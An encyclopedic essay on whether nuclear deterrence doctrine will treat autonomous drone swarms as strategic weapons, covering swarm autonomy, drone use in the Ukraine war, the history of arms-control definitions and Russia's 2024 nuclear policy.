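# Autonomous swarm weapons and nuclear deterrence doctrine

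## Strategic weapons, second strikes and drone swarms

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that share information and coordinate their behaviour without step-by-step human direction. Nuclear planners divide weapons into strategic ones, which they consider able to decide a war or to strike an enemy's homeland or nuclear forces, and tactical ones, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. A small drone with a range of a few kilometres and as much explosive as a grenade is clearly tactical. A thousand of them are harder to classify if they can find their own targets and make up for one another's losses.

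### Deterrence and the forces behind it

A government can deter an attack by threatening unacceptable harm in return (deterrence by punishment) or by making the attack look likely to fail, for instance with air defences or forces spread over many sites (deterrence by denial). Nuclear deterrence rests mostly on punishment, because no country can reliably stop a large missile attack. It therefore depends on the attacker believing that the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability.

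They also sort attacks by target. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear forces, and countervalue attacks target cities, population or industry. Cities cannot be hidden, so even a few surviving warheads can do great damage in retaliation. If an attack destroys 95 per cent of a country's 400 warheads, the remaining twenty are enough to devastate twenty cities. A counterforce attack is therefore worth making only if the attacker's single attempt is nearly perfect.

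Strategic stability exists when each nuclear power can count on its second strike, so none gains by striking first, even in a crisis. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes it as a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational reason to escalate to nuclear use. Stability depends on leaders' beliefs as much as on their weapons. A government that doubts whether its forces would survive a first strike has a reason to fire early, and an opponent who knows of the doubt has a reason to fire even earlier. Thomas Schelling, the American strategist, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

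The United States, Russia and China each keep nuclear weapons on three kinds of carrier:

- **Land-based missiles** sit in silos or ride on mobile launchers. A silo is a hardened shaft in a known place. Its protection lies in concrete, in numbers (an attacker has to hit every silo at nearly the same moment) and in the chance that the missile will have left before the attacking warhead lands. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile, and it survives by moving and hiding.
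- **Missile submarines** carry nuclear ballistic missiles and survive by staying undetected at sea. Most analysts consider them the hardest of the three to destroy.
- **Bombers** survive only if they are in the air, or scattered over other airfields, when the attack arrives. On the ground they are large, thin-skinned and easy to find. The United States took its bombers off round-the-clock alert in 1991, so they now need warning time to get away.

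Many bombers are also dual-capable, or able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. An enemy may attack them for purely conventional reasons, but their owner may think the enemy is trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent. This is a case of entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or command systems overlap so that an attack on one harms the other. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that such misreadings are especially likely early in a war.

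### Three tests of a strategic weapon

The oldest way to classify a weapon as strategic is by its range. American and Soviet negotiators counted a land-based ballistic missile as intercontinental if its range exceeded 5,500 kilometres. A major advantage of using range is that the other side can estimate it from flight tests. But a range limit is based on the assumption that the weapon starts from its owner's territory, so it does not cover a short-range weapon that someone has smuggled to within sight of its target.

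Under another definition, a weapon is strategic if it is aimed at a homeland or at nuclear forces, whatever its size. This seems too broad, because taken strictly it would include a rifle that a saboteur fires at a parked bomber.

A weapon can also be classed as strategic by its effects. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* applies this test when it raises concerns about technologies that "achieve effects once reserved to nuclear weapons". Its example is a non-nuclear attack that cripples the other side's second strike. An attacker might judge this safer than a nuclear attack, because the victim would hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons. Effect is probably the test that matters most in a crisis, but it is also the hardest to write into a treaty, since nobody can inspect an effect in advance.

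The three tests can give different results. Suppose that a drone with a range of ten kilometres takes off from a lorry outside an airfield and destroys a long-range bomber. The drone is a tactical weapon if classified by reach, but a strategic one if classified by target. If it is classified by effect, the answer depends on how many bombers were lost and what other nuclear forces the victim has. Losing one aircraft would barely weaken a second strike, and even losing half the bomber fleet would leave the submarines at sea. Something similar happened in June 2025, when Ukraine struck Russian bomber bases with short-range drones. Two governments could apply different tests to the same attack in good faith and disagree about whether it was an attack on a nuclear deterrent.

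### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a paper for a US Air Force research centre, counts vehicles as a swarm only if they share an objective and autonomously alter their behaviour based on what they communicate to one another. Members of a swarm may be miles apart and need not be alike. Some can carry weapons while others carry sensors, relay radio signals or serve as cheap dummies to draw the defender's fire. If the defender shoots one down, the rest can rearrange themselves to cover the gap.

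Kallenborn uses "drones en masse", or massed drones, to mean many drones used together that don't communicate with each other. People coordinate them, either live or through routes programmed beforehand. From the ground, massed drones and swarms can look identical, which explains much of the loose use of the word "swarm". Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), by the Ukrainian writer Artem Veselov, describes an in-between case in which drones don't communicate and are coordinated entirely by a synchronised plan. Kallenborn himself mistakenly cites the thousand-drone light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example of swarm behaviour, although those drones flew a choreography that Intel's engineers had computed in advance.

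Swarms and massed drones each have practical advantages. Massed drones put a heavy load on human operators, who can follow only so many aircraft at once. But massed drones have no links between them for a defender to jam and no shared control software with flaws to exploit. They are also far easier to build from shop-bought parts. An attacker with a fixed target and time to plan may do better with massed drones than with a swarm.

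Swarming is also the name of a much older tactic. Kallenborn, following John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, describes it as a coordinated attack on a point from all directions, in repeated pulses. Mongol horse archers fought this way in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A drone swarm suits the tactic well, but its drones could also spread out to search a forest.

### Degrees of autonomy

A drone can take over three jobs from a person: navigating (holding its course without a pilot or satellite signals), coordinating (dividing tasks and synchronizing actions with other drones), and selecting targets. In Ukraine, navigation came first. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) dates flight automation to 2022 and lists target recognition and strike coordination among the later additions. The three jobs can be automated separately, however. A drone may select its own target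 without coordinating with other drones, and a well-coordinated group may still wait for a person to approve every shot.

Larger swarms need more autonomy. If an operator needs ten seconds to check each target, checking one target for each of eight drones takes eighty seconds. For a thousand drones it takes nearly three hours, by which time most of them will have run out of battery. The number of possible communication links grows even faster, from 28 among eight drones to 499,500 among a thousand. Designers can reduce the traffic by having each drone communicate only with its neighbours, but no person could follow it even then. Kallenborn concludes that a truly massive swarm would probably need autonomous movement and targeting. He calls this an armed fully autonomous drone swarm, which he counts among weapons of mass destruction.

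The argument is stronger for movement than for targeting. A person can give a single approval to attack everything of a certain kind within a certain area and leave the details to the machines. Whether that still counts as human control is disputed. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that this leaves room for argument about what is appropriate, above all under heavy jamming. Jamming also creates pressure for autonomy, regardless of how many drones there are, because a drone that has lost its radio link must either operate without human direction or fail.

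### What armies had fielded by late 2026

Ukraine's army has the best-documented combat use of coordinating drones, and the groups are small. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* excerpts a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report on software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. An officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones, and that others had used as many as eight. The company's chief executive mentioned tests with 25. In a common mission, one drone scouts a Russian trench and two others carry small bombs. The operator sets the zone and, once the scout has spotted a position, gives the command to engage. The drones then determine among themselves which one releases its bombs and when.

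A year later Militarnyi was still using the same three numbers, which may mean that the groups had not grown or only that nobody had published newer figures. Veselov judged that neither Ukraine nor Russia had reached autonomous swarm warfare at scale. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, make a bigger claim, that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They develop such systems themselves, and the total covers every mission the software supported, so it doesn't measure how often several drones coordinated an attack. They say the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. This seems to be tighter control than in the trench mission, where the drones made the final choice of moment and weapon.

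Other Ukrainian systems automate less. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes cargo drones that fly without GPS, on routes a computer calculates for the whole group to prevent collisions. One operator switches between the drones and takes manual control in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry does not describe the drones changing their plans in response to one another, so they are closer to massed drones than to a swarm.

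Russia attacks with large numbers of drones but little coordination between them. According to Militarnyi, it builds thousands of Shahed-type attack drones a month. It sends them in raids of hundreds, mixed with decoys, mostly along assigned routes. Some now carry radios that pass signals from drone to drone. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 strike using these radios, one jet-powered drone hit a Kyiv business centre while another circled at nearly three kilometres, filming and relaying the control signal. Although the drones were networked, a person flew them remotely.

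On 2 December 2026 Russian drones over Kyiv showed the opposite combination, autonomy without coordination. Ukrainian jamming had cut off their satellite navigation and radio control. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes a presidential adviser as saying that the drones were now striking the city practically "at random" on their own guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026) adds in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

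The only public account of a group of drones that both coordinated and chose whom to kill is unconfirmed. According to Small Wars Journal, a Ukrainian drone developer says that in mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their radio link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human approval. The developer has an obvious interest in being believed, and Ukraine's official position is that it fields no such weapons.

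Elsewhere, ambitions for swarms exceed what has been demonstrated. In late 2025, The Cipher Brief found programmes and prototypes, including American contracts for software to coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of vehicles and an uncrewed Chinese carrier aircraft that can reportedly release up to a hundred smaller drones. Hauschild (2026), in *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*, reports that David Petraeus, the former CIA director, said in September 2026 that there was "no defence" against swarms. That overstates the threat, since an American microwave weapon brought down 49 small drones at once in an August 2025 test described by The Cipher Brief, though such weapons work only at very short range.

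Most of the famous drone attacks, including the nightly raids on Ukrainian cities and the June 2025 strike on Russia's bombers, used massed or remotely piloted drones. These attacks are good evidence of what cheap drones can destroy, but not of what swarms can do, since hardly anyone has used a swarm yet.

### Four ways to absorb a new weapon

The question of whether nuclear doctrine will absorb drone swarms has four separate parts. The first is whether a government's declaratory policy, its public statements about when it might use nuclear weapons, will name a swarm attack as a possible ground for doing so. The government would then be treating the swarm as a non-nuclear strategic attack, one with effects so grave that the victim does not rule out a nuclear reply. The second is whether nuclear forces will come to include autonomous vehicles, either to carry warheads or to guard the existing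 carriers. The third is whether a government will build swarms as a substitute for nuclear weapons, hoping they would frighten an enemy as much. The fourth is whether governments will limit swarms by treaty as a separate class of weapon, as they once limited long-range missiles.

A government can answer yes to one of these questions without answering yes to the others. For example, a state could threaten nuclear retaliation for a swarm attack and still think that swarms of its own would have no value as a deterrent. Rejection would mean answering no to all four. Governments would continue to treat swarms of any size as conventional weapons, respond to them with conventional defences and reprisals, and leave their nuclear threats, forces and treaties unchanged.

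## How weapons have moved between the tactical and strategic classes

Since the 1950s, governments have many times changed which weapons they count as strategic and which as tactical, often without changing the weapons. American and Soviet negotiators made many of these changes in treaties, which needed definitions that both sides could check. Other changes came through speeches, budgets and export rules. The arguments were mostly about range, target and effect, but negotiators often found it easier to classify a weapon by the type of vehicle that carries it.

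### Range and carrier in the SALT and INF treaties

SALT II, the 1979 treaty from the second round of the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, set the range threshold for intercontinental missiles at 5,500 kilometres. That was the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union (treaty text, Federation of American Scientists, 1979).

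The negotiators counted every ballistic missile launcher on a nuclear-powered submarine, whatever the missile's range, presumably because a submarine can bring even a short-range missile close to the enemy's coast. This is the treaty rule that comes closest to covering a short-range drone that a lorry carries close to its target.

The SALT II treaty counted the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev as heavy bombers. It also covered later types that could perform a heavy bomber's mission equally well, and any bomber equipped with cruise missiles that could fly more than 600 kilometres. An aircraft that looked like a heavy bomber was exempt only if it had visible features showing that it couldn't perform that mission. The other side had to be able to verify those features itself, in practice mostly by satellite. The Soviet Union promised to alter 31 Myasishchev tankers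 to meet this requirement.

SALT II never entered into force. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), each government still said it would comply as long as the other did, and they renewed the understanding under President Reagan in 1982. The definitions therefore had practical force for some years, although they were not law.

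In the first round of talks, which began in 1969, Soviet negotiators had proposed a different test: a weapon would be strategic if it could reach the other side's homeland from where it was deployed. This would have included American nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe and on aircraft carriers, but not the Soviet intermediate-range missiles that threatened Western Europe, because those could not reach the United States. The Americans refused, arguing that the aircraft were there to defend allies, and the Soviet side dropped the demand in 1974. Moscow tried again to include the aircraft in the early 1980s, also without success. According to the historical narrative in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), it proposed a ceiling of 300 for each side that would cover nuclear-capable aircraft as well as medium-range missiles, with British and French forces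 counting towards the Western total.

Each side favoured the test that exempted its own weapons. The Soviet argument still had some merit, because a nuclear bomb dropped on Kyiv does the same damage whether the aircraft took off from England or North Dakota.

The range line also left a gap for missiles that fell just short of it. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres. It could hit Western Europe and most of Asia, but its range was 500 kilometres short of the intercontinental class. NATO responded by planning to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. This eventually led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which defined a new class of ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres and banned it. The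 two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection. Despite the treaty's name, the ban also covered missiles with conventional warheads.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is probably the clearest case of governments agreeing on a new class of weapon. Both sides had reason to agree, because the treaty rid NATO of the SS-20 threat and Moscow of American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The class reappeared after the treaty collapsed in 2019. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* describes a US ground launcher, Typhon, whose Tomahawk cruise missiles the treaty would have banned.

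### The Backfire bomber

The Tupolev-22M, a supersonic Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire, did not fit clearly into either class. The Space Review calls its designation a political ruse, because it made an almost entirely new aircraft sound like a version of the older medium-range Tu-22. Its designers intended it for medium-range bombing and attacks on American aircraft carriers. Soviet negotiators concluded that it was a medium bomber and did not belong in a treaty on strategic arms. Many Americans suspected that it could reach the United States with aerial refueling or on a one-way flight. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) ranks its status "among the most vexing issues" of the treaty talks.

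The range test works well for a missile, which flies once along a predictable path, but a bomber's range depends on its load, height, speed and refuelling, and on whether it must return. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a Soviet representative giving a bomber's radius of action as 2,200 kilometres. A radius covers the flight out and back, so this would allow roughly 4,400 kilometres one way, still short of the 5,500-kilometre line. American intelligence agencies disagreed about how much further the bomber could actually fly.

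Neither side wanted to give way because each Backfire added to the list would have required the Soviet Union to give up another missile launcher or bomber. As of November 1978 the Soviet Union had 1,398 intercontinental missile launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers, according to the data exchange that the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces. SALT II would have required it to reduce that total of 2,504 to 2,250. At thirty aircraft a year, production from the signing to the end of 1985, when the treaty was due to expire, would have added nearly two hundred Backfires.

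The two governments settled the matter outside the treaty. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement about Backfire and confirmed that production would not exceed thirty a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of these commitments. As quoted in the Office of the Historian's *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership*, the statement calls Backfire a "medium-range bomber" and commits the Soviet Union not to give it intercontinental reach, by in-flight refuelling or any other means. This version no longer includes the 2,200-kilometre figure. The Soviet Union kept its classification of the aircraft, and the United States got a limit on production after its negotiators had failed to get the aircraft counted.

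The cap was hard to check because satellites could show only the aircraft that came out of the factory. The CIA produced *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* because intelligence analysts worried that output had exceeded thirty a year. Still, the arrangement was useful enough for the Soviet Union to give a similar assurance in 1991, alongside the START treaty. Backfires were among the bombers that Ukrainian drones struck in June 2025, so the old dispute over whether the Backfire is a strategic weapon also affects how to classify that attack.

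### Conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles

In the 2000s the United States considered putting conventional warheads on a few of its long-range missiles built for nuclear war, so that it could hit a distant target, such as a terrorist camp, within about an hour. Russia objected that its early-warning crews could not tell a conventional launch from a nuclear one, and many members of Congress had the same worry.

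New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, classified warheads by the missile that carried them. Any warhead on a deployed intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile counted towards the limit of 1,550, whether it was nuclear or conventional. Russia wanted this rule because it feared that accurate conventional warheads could threaten its missile silos. The United States could accept it because it planned to deploy too few conventional warheads to use up much of its allowance. Under the rule, the two countries didn't have to agree on how dangerous a conventional warhead is, and inspectors didn't have to look inside one.

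Under New START, bombers no longer counted toward the treaty's limits if their owner converted them to carry only conventional weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) complains that the United States had removed 41 B-52H bombers and 56 submarine launch tubes from the count through conversions that Russia could not verify. Russia was not a neutral judge, but the complaint shows the weakness of a rule that lets a weapon change class through a modification that the other side doubts is permanent. The treaty expired in February 2026 with the dispute unresolved.

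### Ogarkov and the test of effect

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, made the best-known attempt to move conventional weapons into the strategic class because of their effects. On 9 May 1984 he argued in the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that new technology was increasing the destructive potential of conventional weapons at least tenfold and bringing them close to weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness. His examples included long-range precision weapons, systems that link reconnaissance directly to strikes, and uncrewed aircraft.

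Ogarkov also thought that nuclear weapons were losing their military use. The year before, he had written that "only suicides can gamble on a nuclear first strike", since the victim would always keep enough warheads to inflict unacceptable damage (FitzGerald, *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War*, 1986). He argued that the two arsenals were too large, and their bases too varied, for a single strike to destroy them. His claim compared conventional and nuclear weapons as means of fighting a war in a theatre such as Central Europe, where either might destroy airfields and tank divisions. He did not suggest that conventional weapons could eliminate the ability to launch a second strike, and his other writings from those years imply that they could not.

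The party leadership moved Ogarkov to another post in September 1984. His claim did not lead to a treaty category for precision weapons or a count of them, but the idea persisted. A US Department of Defense paper on post-Soviet military thought reports that Russian officers were describing information technologies as comparable in their effects to weapons of mass destruction. By then they had watched American precision weapons defeat an Iraqi army with largely Soviet equipment. This gave them a strong reason to take the comparison seriously, and perhaps to exaggerate it when asking for money.

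Russia's 2014 military doctrine adopted the term "non-nuclear deterrence" for diplomatic, military and technical measures that prevent aggression without nuclear weapons. It also listed precision weapons among the forceful instruments of strategic deterrence. Russia could reclassify these weapons by their effect without needing other countries' agreement. Cruise missiles, previously tools for winning battles, became part of the same deterrent as the nuclear forces, at least on paper.

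The war in Ukraine has been a hard test of the claim. Since 2022 Russia has fired thousands of precision missiles at Ukrainian cities, power stations and bases without forcing Ukraine to give in. Nuclear threats seem to have had more effect, though a limited one. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* credits them with slowing American arms deliveries. It also argues that conventional weapons that can do jobs once reserved for nuclear ones have an advantage, because they let a government respond without crossing the nuclear threshold. Ogarkov's comparison can therefore support either treating the new weapons as nearly nuclear or using them freely because they are not nuclear.

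### Battlefield nuclear weapons

In the 1950s the US government tried to treat short-range nuclear weapons as ordinary arms. NSC 162/2, a National Security Council policy of October 1953, said that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". President Eisenhower told reporters in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them like bullets, provided the targets were strictly military. The army deployed nuclear artillery and later a small launcher, the Davy Crockett, which fired a nuclear projectile only a few kilometres. Eisenhower wanted to treat nuclear weapons this way because nuclear firepower was cheaper than matching the Soviet army's troop numbers.

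These weapons were tactical by range and target, but their effects made that label hard to accept, especially in Germany. Carte Blanche, a 1955 NATO air exercise, simulated more than 300 nuclear strikes in a few days, and the umpires estimated 1.7 million German dead. As the Soviet Union built its own battlefield nuclear weapons, it also became harder to imagine that either side would use only small ones.

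The large withdrawals came in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Bush mainly worried that the Soviet government might lose control of thousands of small warheads as the country broke up. After the Warsaw Pact dissolved, he also had little use for nuclear shells that could reach only Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

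The pledges came without a treaty or inspections because a nuclear artillery shell fits in an ordinary bunker, so neither side could have counted the other's. They worked quickly because both leaders wanted the weapons gone. But they left the United States unable to check whether Russia had done everything it promised, and Russia kept a large stock of tactical warheads.

Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress in 2018 that he didn't believe there was such a thing as a tactical nuclear weapon, because any nuclear use would change a war strategically. But the same administration put a low-yield warhead, the W76-2, on the Trident submarine missile. The warhead is intended as a limited option for a regional war, but Trident is a strategic missile, and a Russian radar operator couldn't tell which warhead an incoming one carried.

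In 2026 the Pentagon moved further towards tactical use. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that a review of nuclear forces will recommend more limited options below the strategic level, which probably means more types of short-range, lower-yield weapons. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, previewed it in August. Colby argues that the American stakes in a regional crisis would not be existential, so a president might well refuse to launch a strategic attack with consequences out of proportion to the dispute, and an enemy would know that. In his view, the threat of a limited strike would be more credible. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also recommended new air-launched and ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons in a draft bill.

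Colby and Correll said that declaratory policy would stay the same, and Correll said the purpose was to raise an adversary's threshold for nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) asks whether the United States will come to rely on threatening to start a nuclear war in defence of its allies. But it also notes that the review might reduce the emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces, which has driven much of the arms race. Some in Congress dislike the plan for that reason, because they think threats of limited use are credible only if the United States is also superior at the strategic level.

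### Drones as missiles and drones as aircraft

SALT II already dealt with pilotless aircraft in 1979. Its definition of an air-launched cruise missile covered an uncrewed, self-propelled, guided vehicle that flies on aerodynamic lift and delivers a weapon. An unarmed drone was exempt only if it differed externally from a cruise missile. Once either side had tested or deployed one vehicle with a weapon, every vehicle of that type counted as armed. The two governments also promised not to convert unarmed drones into cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, or the reverse.

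The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile more simply, as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift over most of its flight path. It banned ground-launched cruise missiles that delivered weapons over distances from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. This definition was adequate in 1987, but in 2001 the United States began to arm the Predator drone, and later the larger Reaper. A Reaper has no pilot aboard, flies on wings and an engine, carries missiles and bombs, takes off from the ground and can fly well over 500 kilometres. The Russian Foreign Ministry says it has raised the matter since 2001, and that such drones fully meet the treaty's definition and can perform missions similar to those of the banned missiles.

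The State Department answered in a December 2017 fact sheet, which DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) reproduces at length. The department said that "missile" in the treaty meant a one-way system, and that the Predator, the Reaper and similar aircraft return for reuse. Thomas Moore, a former Senate committee staffer, had offered a weaker defence in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014). He argued that Moscow had not shown any particular American drone to be a weapon-delivery vehicle, but by then American drones had been firing missiles in several countries for more than a decade.

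Russia's charge had some basis in the literal wording of the definition, which doesn't specify whether the vehicle returns. The American reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "missile" and the rest of the treaty, which refers throughout to launchers that a drone taking off from a runway doesn't have. Russia pressed the charge most publicly after the United States had accused it of testing a banned cruise missile, so the complaint also served as a counter-accusation. Nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute before the treaty ended.

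The American test would cover some attack drones of the 2020s. A Shahed-type drone flies one way, explodes on its target and can travel well over 500 kilometres from a ground launcher. By the logic of the 2017 fact sheet, it is a ground-launched cruise missile that the INF Treaty would have banned. Russia now builds thousands of these drones a month, compared with the 2,692 missiles that the two superpowers destroyed over three years under the treaty.

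The other reclassification of drones concerned exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement now of 35 countries, seeks to limit the spread of systems that can deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Since 1987 its members have applied a strong presumption of denial to exports of Category I systems, meaning missiles or drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The regime does not cover crewed aircraft, so the Reaper drone faced tighter limits than the F-16 fighter, which can carry far more and fly much faster.

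Washington wanted to relax the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules on drones for commercial reasons as much as military ones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) traces the effort to a 2017 white paper, followed by a 2018 proposal to loosen the rules for drones below a certain speed. The other members did not agree, so on 24 July 2020 the Trump administration decided on its own to treat selected Category I drones that could not exceed 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, where the presumption of denial doesn't apply. The White House said the old standards favoured countries outside the regime and hurt American industry. Speed was a new test, and a fairly crude way of separating a patrol drone from a cruise missile. The Biden administration kept the policy.

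On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) reported that this cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper-type drones. According to Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025), an official wanted the United States to become the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could set a precedent for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, whose owners could also point to their growing role in ordinary warfare.

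Range still partly separates tactical from strategic weapons. According to the law firm Steptoe, a Commerce Department rule of August 2026 lets exporters send many drones with less than three hours' endurance and less than 300 kilometres' range to most countries without a licence, but keeps missile-technology controls on drones that can fly further. The small, short-range drones that would make up most swarms have thus moved further from the strategic class, at least in American export law.

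### Whether swarms could make the same move

Treaty-makers have succeeded in classifying weapons when they had something they could count, a stable definition, and governments that gained from the result. Swarms are hard to count. SALT II limited launchers partly because satellites could see them, and missile silos cannot move. A swarm has no fixed size or home. It can travel in ordinary containers, and its members may be commercial drones recently used to inspect crops. SALT II's type rule would add to the problem, because once one drone of a given model had flown in a swarm, every drone of that model would count. For a popular model, that could mean hundreds of thousands of drones.

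Negotiators could count the vehicles that carry drones instead of the drones themselves, as they did with submarines and with bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles. This might work for large uncrewed aircraft that release dozens of smaller drones, since such aircraft need runways and hangars. It would not cover lorries, which are the more worrying carriers for anyone guarding a bomber base.

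A stable definition is even harder to write for swarms. Range and carrier are physical facts, but a swarm differs from massed drones in its software, which an owner can change overnight without visible signs. SALT II's requirement of external differences therefore doesn't help. Weight thresholds don't help either, because the export rules assess each drone separately, even though 250 drones carrying two kilograms each have the same total payload as one Category I missile at the 500-kilogram limit. Adding up the payloads wouldn't solve the problem, since the damage depends on where the drones go. Two kilograms of explosive on each of fifty parked bombers would do far more strategic harm than 500 kilograms detonated in one place.

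Governments also have little reason to want a treaty class now. Russia has lost bombers to drones, but it depends on attack drones in Ukraine. Ukraine would give up one of its few ways to strike deep inside Russia. The United States has argued for nearly a decade that drones deserve looser rules, and China is the largest manufacturer of small ones. These incentives could change faster than the technical obstacles. The Soviet Union agreed to abolish intermediate-range missiles only after American ones had arrived in Europe, and no country yet has a swarm force large enough to frighten a rival into a similar deal.

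The 1991 withdrawals suggest that governments can remove weapons without counting them if both sides want them gone. Ogarkov's successors acted unilaterally when they declared that precision weapons were part of strategic deterrence. A government that wanted to treat a swarm attack as grounds for nuclear use could do the same. It might prefer to leave the definition vague so that an attacker could not plan to stay just below the threshold.

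## What nuclear doctrines say about drones and other non-nuclear attacks

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Russia appears to be the only one whose published conditions for using them mention drones. The United States, Britain, France, Pakistan and North Korea use broader phrases, such as "vital interests" or "strategic attack", that could cover a sufficiently damaging drone attack. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, though India makes an exception for chemical and biological attacks. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and publishes no policy on their use. No government's published policy distinguishes between a swarm and massed drones.

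### Russia's 2024 text

President Putin approved Russia's current nuclear deterrence policy on 19 November 2024, replacing an edition from June 2020. The official English version is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Drones appear in its lists of military risks that Russia expects nuclear deterrence to neutralise (paragraph 15) and of conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons (paragraph 19).

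Paragraph 15(b) covers an adversary's missile defences, its precision and hypersonic weapons, and its "unmanned combat vehicles of various basing modes". *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), a translation by the US Naval War College's Russia Maritime Studies Institute, puts the last item more plainly as "attack drones of various basing". The doctrine's 2020 edition listed only aerial armed drones. The new wording also covers sea drones, presumably because Ukrainian naval drones had by then sunk several Russian warships.

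In a collection of expert comments by Krivolapov, Trenin and colleagues for the Russian International Affairs Council, Moscow security scholar Pyotr Topychkanov points out that having such weapons near Russia is not in itself a ground for nuclear use. The same list includes large military exercises near Russia's borders, which NATO holds regularly. He suggests that Russia uses the list to tell Western governments which trends it considers dangerous.

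Paragraph 19(e), which had no counterpart in 2020, goes much further. Russia might use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" and on their crossing of its border. The examples given include tactical aircraft, cruise missiles and unmanned vehicles. The attack need not involve nuclear weapons or endanger the Russian state. Under the 2020 edition, only data on a ballistic missile launch could justify nuclear use before an attack had landed.

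The document does not define "massive". Oleg Krivolapov, a specialist on American policy at the Russian Academy of Sciences, writes that the leadership will decide according to circumstances. The vagueness is deliberate, since paragraph 16 lists keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as a principle of deterrence. If "massive" depends only on numbers, Ukraine has probably met the condition many times. Russia's Defence Ministry reported shooting down 524 drones in one night in May 2025.

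*Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), interprets the clause on massive air attacks more narrowly. Russian thinking about ballistic missile launches has for years concerned a major attack on the country's nuclear arsenal and leadership, and PISM argues that the clause belongs in the same context. Several hundred slow propeller drones could not destroy Russia's missile silos, so on this view the clause would not cover them. A raid that mixed drones with hundreds of cruise missiles would be much harder to judge in the time available.

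The clause also covers only weapons that cross Russia's border. Drones released from a lorry inside Russia do not cross it in flight, so the clause fits the June 2025 attack on Russia's bombers poorly. Russia could argue that the drones crossed the border in the lorry, but the wording describes weapons already in the air. It is also unclear which border applies. Russia claims Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions as its own, so under those claims a raid on occupied Donetsk crosses the Russian border.

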